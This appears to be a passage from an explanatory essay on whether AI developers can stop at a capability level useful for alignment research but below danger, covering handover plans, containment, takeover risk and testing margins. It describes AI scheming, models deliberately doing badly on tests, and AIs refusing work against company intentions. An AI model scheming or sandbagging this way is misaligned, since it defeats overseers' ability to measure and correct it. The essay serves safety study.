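Better checking could lower *R* without making the AI more capable. If debate let people recognise correct work from an AI at 120, they would no longer need the one at 135. Researchers can begin to test this by giving non-experts AI help on questions that only experts can answer, then comparing their conclusions with the experts'. On alignment questions that even experts can't answer, researchers would have to assume that the method still worked.

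## Can developers build an AI that is useful for alignment and stop there?

Suppose some level of capability lies above the research threshold *R* and below the danger threshold *D*. Developers still have to train an AI to that level, recognise that they have reached it, and put off training a stronger one until the alignment work is done. In a February 2026 Redwood Research post on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt and Julian Stastny describe one way to try this.

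### Handing over at the lowest level that works

Greenblatt and Stastny recommend handing safety research over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed to do it. They have in mind a developer in a hurry, and would much prefer more time. They give several reasons for choosing a weaker AI:

- A more capable AI is more likely to scheme, and its scheming is harder to detect.
- People can oversee a weaker AI more easily on any given task, so they have a better chance of training it to make a real effort.
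- Containment is more likely to hold during training, when an AI might have bad aims for a while even if later training removes them.
- A thief or a dishonest employee could do less harm with it.

Greenblatt and Stastny mostly dismiss speed as a reason to wait for a smarter AI. They imagine a weaker AI that works 20 times as fast as people and a stronger one that works 500 times as fast. If the first job after handover would take people two years, the weaker AI needs about five weeks and the stronger one about a day and a half. But people would already have spent at least a few months making the handover safe, so the stronger AI shortens only the smaller part of the schedule. The weaker AI could also decide whether to hand over to a more capable successor.

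Greenblatt later worked with Thomas Larsen on a plan for when to stop, which another writer summarises in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. The plan uses two levels of general capability. "Min-H" is the lowest level at which AIs could take over safety work, once people had improved their alignment and any particular skills they lacked. "Max-C" is the highest level at which containment still works without preventing too much useful research. Min-H corresponds closely to *R* for a handover, and Max-C to *D*.

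By default, a company would stop at Min-H. More capable AIs can do more safety research each month up to that level, but beyond it people have to understand the research before they can rely on it, so a smarter contained AI would spend much of its time waiting for them. The company might stop earlier if it had a large lead over its competitors, or continue if it were confident that its methods would prevent scheming at a higher level.

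Greenblatt and Larsen don't require Min-H to be below Max-C. If containment stops working first, they think a company with competitors close behind should probably accept some risk of losing control to gain more time to prepare the handover. They assume a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, and write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even under their plan. They therefore recommend a way to use the time available without implying that it is enough.

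### A first system that improves the next

The first AIs don't have to be perfectly aligned if they are good enough to make their successors better, which is the hope behind the "Basin of Good Deference". People can also make up for a particular weakness for a while. For example, if the AIs are ready to take over everything except strategy, people can keep making the strategic decisions until later AIs improve.

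Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, after a good start, the AIs would have more than a 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. How much lead they need depends on what the post calls the "deference-goodness tax". This is the effort it takes to keep the AIs trustworthy and competent at safety work, as a fraction of the effort it takes to make them more capable. If the same resources have to do both jobs, and *m* months of capability work are needed, a tax of *τ* adds

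*τ* × *m* months.

When *m* is two months, a tax of 50% adds one month. If safety takes ten times as much effort as capability, which Greenblatt and Stastny consider possible, the tax adds 20 months, which is longer than the longest lead in the plan with Larsen. The AIs might give developers more time, for example by helping to negotiate an agreement with competitors. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect the tax to become small eventually.

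The 90% figure applies only after a good start, and they don't know exactly what would count as one. They expect testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it. Much of the testing depends on human judgement, which AIs can't speed up much until they are nearly ready for handover.

Greenblatt and Stastny also have no particular solution if an AI fit for handover is already far beyond human ability, or could get there within a month. In that case *R* for a handover is well above *D*, and developers can't find a safe stopping point by targeting a capability level more precisely.

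### Strengthening the skills that research needs

Developers might be able to hand alignment work over to a weaker AI if they first improved the skills whose weakness would otherwise limit it. This would lower *R*, whereas removing hacking or persuasion skills would raise *D*. Greenblatt and Stastny mainly want to improve the AI's conceptual research and its judgement without feedback.

They expect companies to neglect these skills. A company soon finds out if its model writes bad programs, because customers complain. But customers can't easily tell which of two models gives better advice on a question whose answer won't be known for ten years. Models could therefore become extremely good at AI research before they are much use for the hardest safety work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were similarly uneven, being much better at engineering than at judgement.

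Greenblatt and Stastny suggest several ways to improve the profile:

- Train the AI on tasks that require judgement but also have a score, such as forecasting, or games in which the player is very unsure how the game works.
- Pay people to produce and grade examples of conceptual work, even if this is slow and expensive.
- Find out which kinds of training improve the skills they want, then do much more of that training.
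- Make the AI extremely good at a narrow skill that safety research can use, such as proving theorems.

The goal is to make AIs ready for safety research sooner relative to when they become more dangerous. Suppose the extra training makes them ready six months earlier, but they also become more dangerous two months earlier. Safety researchers who plan to use the AIs gain four months. But anyone working on something the AIs don't speed up, such as persuading governments to agree to a pause, has two months less to do it.

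One critic of such plans thinks the second effect could be large, because the same weaknesses hold back both AI research and alignment research. Current models reason poorly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing these faults would also help researchers make AI more capable. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

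Training a narrow skill can also improve others. The critic points out that training models on logic problems has raised their scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The instruction "let's think step by step", a seemingly harmless way to get a model to reflect before answering, worked on many kinds of problem and, in the critic's account, led to later reasoning models. A method for improving philosophical reasoning might be just as general, and a less careful developer could copy it.

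The critic would be less worried if somebody showed that a language model could improve at a narrow skill through a method that didn't also work for other skills. Claude Opus 4.7 got better at programming while its hacking ability stayed about the same, but this shows at most that two related skills can develop at different rates. It isn't evidence that developers can improve a model's judgement about alignment without improving its judgement about AI research.

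Better reasoning may also be the wrong thing to work on. The critic expects it to come with more capable models anyway, while companies still can't reliably stop their models from flattering users. Improving an AI's research skills doesn't make a handover safe if people don't trust it to use them honestly. The critic would rather work on alignment directly, but isn't confident that improving those skills does more harm than good.

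Greenblatt and Stastny's own view of the risks gives this objection some support. They think that on the present course, slightly more of the danger comes from AIs that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from AIs that scheme. But they think scheming probably accounts for most of the remaining danger for a careful developer with several months' lead, which is the kind of developer most likely to follow their plan. Better conceptual reasoning does little to stop a model from scheming.

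Better conceptual ability could even make scheming worse. Rogero fears that an AI that reasons better about goals may be more likely to notice that its own goals differ from its developers'. One participant in the debate considered an AI that is misaligned but not reflective enough to realise it. People would want such an AI to have as little conceptual ability as possible for its general level of capability, the opposite of what Greenblatt and Stastny recommend.

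A defender of the plan replied that the fair comparison is between two AIs with the same conceptual ability. If developers can get that ability from a weaker model, that model should be worse at other things scheming requires, such as reasoning without leaving a human-readable record. But this helps only if the developer stops at the weaker model. A company that keeps training until a fixed date will end up with a model that is as strong as it would otherwise have been and better at reasoning about how to deceive the company.

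### An AI that argues for a pause

Dai proposes a different use for better judgement in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026). An AI with enough strategic skill might realise that it isn't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to build its successors safely. It could then say so and help people arrange a worldwide pause.

Recognising that it can't solve alignment probably takes an AI less ability than solving it, because an AI can tell that a problem is beyond it without knowing the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares saw an honest AI's admission that it was stuck as a reason not to have AI do the research, but Dai thought the admission could be useful.

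Dai had hoped to improve AIs' philosophical reasoning so that aligned AIs could guide people through the development of stronger ones, but he came to think this might be too hard. Like philosophy, high-level strategy gives little feedback, but it has a clearer aim and builds on more ordinary kinds of planning that are easier to train.

He doesn't want AIs simply to refuse to work on more capable systems. Refusing would go against the company's intentions, and the company could probably train the AI to stop. An AI that gave its reasons and left the decision to people would not disobey anyone.

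The proposal works only if AIs of roughly human ability are already aligned. Dai warns that a misaligned AI could use the same strategic skill to take over more easily. The AI would also have to influence governments and companies, so it might need to be highly persuasive, which is one of the abilities that make an AI hard to contain.

Commenters on the post doubted that a lack of insight was the main obstacle to a pause. Many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't get the rest of the world to stop. One commenter also worried that companies might successfully train their AIs to underestimate the danger. Greenblatt and Stastny have a similar concern about their own plan. An AI with good judgement might tell a company's staff that the company was being reckless, which would give the company's leaders a reason to train the AI differently or ignore its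 advice.

### How easy is it to miss the gap?

Suppose the gap between *R* and *D* is 5 points on an invented scale, and each new model a company releases is 8 points more capable than the last. If the releases are equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the gap, the chance that one lands inside it is 5/8, or about 63%.

The company also has to know that it has landed there. If its tests can be wrong by up to 1.5 points in either direction, it can be sure only when the measured score is at least 1.5 points inside each edge. That leaves a target 2 points wide, which a release will hit about one time in four. In general, for a gap of width *g*, a maximum error of *e* and releases *s* points apart, the chance is

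(*g* − 2*e*) / *s*,

as long as the answer is between 0 and 1. The table shows how the chance changes with different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Width of target | Chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 25% |
| Releases are 4 points apart | 2 points | 50% |
| Tests can be wrong by 2.5 points | 0 | 0% |
| Stronger research skills lower *R* by 2 points | 4 points | 50% |
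| The same skills also help the AI scheme, lowering *D* by 2 points | 2 points | 25% |

The distance between releases is probably the easiest part to fix. Developers save copies of a model during training and can test those too. Sonnet 5, for example, worked on a partly trained version of Opus 4.8. If the copies in the example are no more than 2 points apart, at least one is certain to hit the target. But if the gap is less than 3 points wide, the company can't be sure that any copy is inside it, however many it saves.

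Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that developers might use a binary search to avoid overshooting a skill, with each test halving the range where the right level could be. However, if developers search among saved copies from one training run, they may already have trained a model that is too capable. Greenblatt and Stastny worry about this kind of situation because a company that has built an AI it can't contain might use it even if it knows the AI is scheming.

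The company can be less careful at the lower edge, because choosing a model slightly below *R* might only waste some time, while choosing one above *D* could be disastrous. If it keeps the safety margin only at the upper edge, the target grows to 3.5 points and the chance of hitting it rises to about 44%. This assumes that people can tell when a model's alignment work isn't good enough. If they can't, a model that is too weak may lead them to build an unsafe successor.

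Errors at the upper edge may be larger than the example allows. The best models are already close to the limit of what some tests can measure, and a scheming model might deliberately do badly. In both cases the score would understate the model's ability, so the company would probably overshoot. The example also treats the edges as known, but Greenblatt and Stastny aren't sure which skills a handover requires.

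Developers who reach the gap may also find it hard to stay there. Better software can make a model more useful without further training, as Braun expected in his own research, and may make it more dangerous too. A company that stopped 1 point below *D* would have to keep testing the same model and might have to tighten containment as the software improved.

A company may have little interest in stopping. Rogero predicts that even if a suitable level of capability exists, the leading laboratories would go straight past it in search of more. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect companies to train past the levels in their plan, then hand over to AI too late because they want to keep people involved. A company that stopped alone could lose its lead within months, so some proposals would slow its competitors as well. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, wants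 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox explain that its plan depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway self-improvement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means developing the ability to slow AI development before knowing whether it will be needed.
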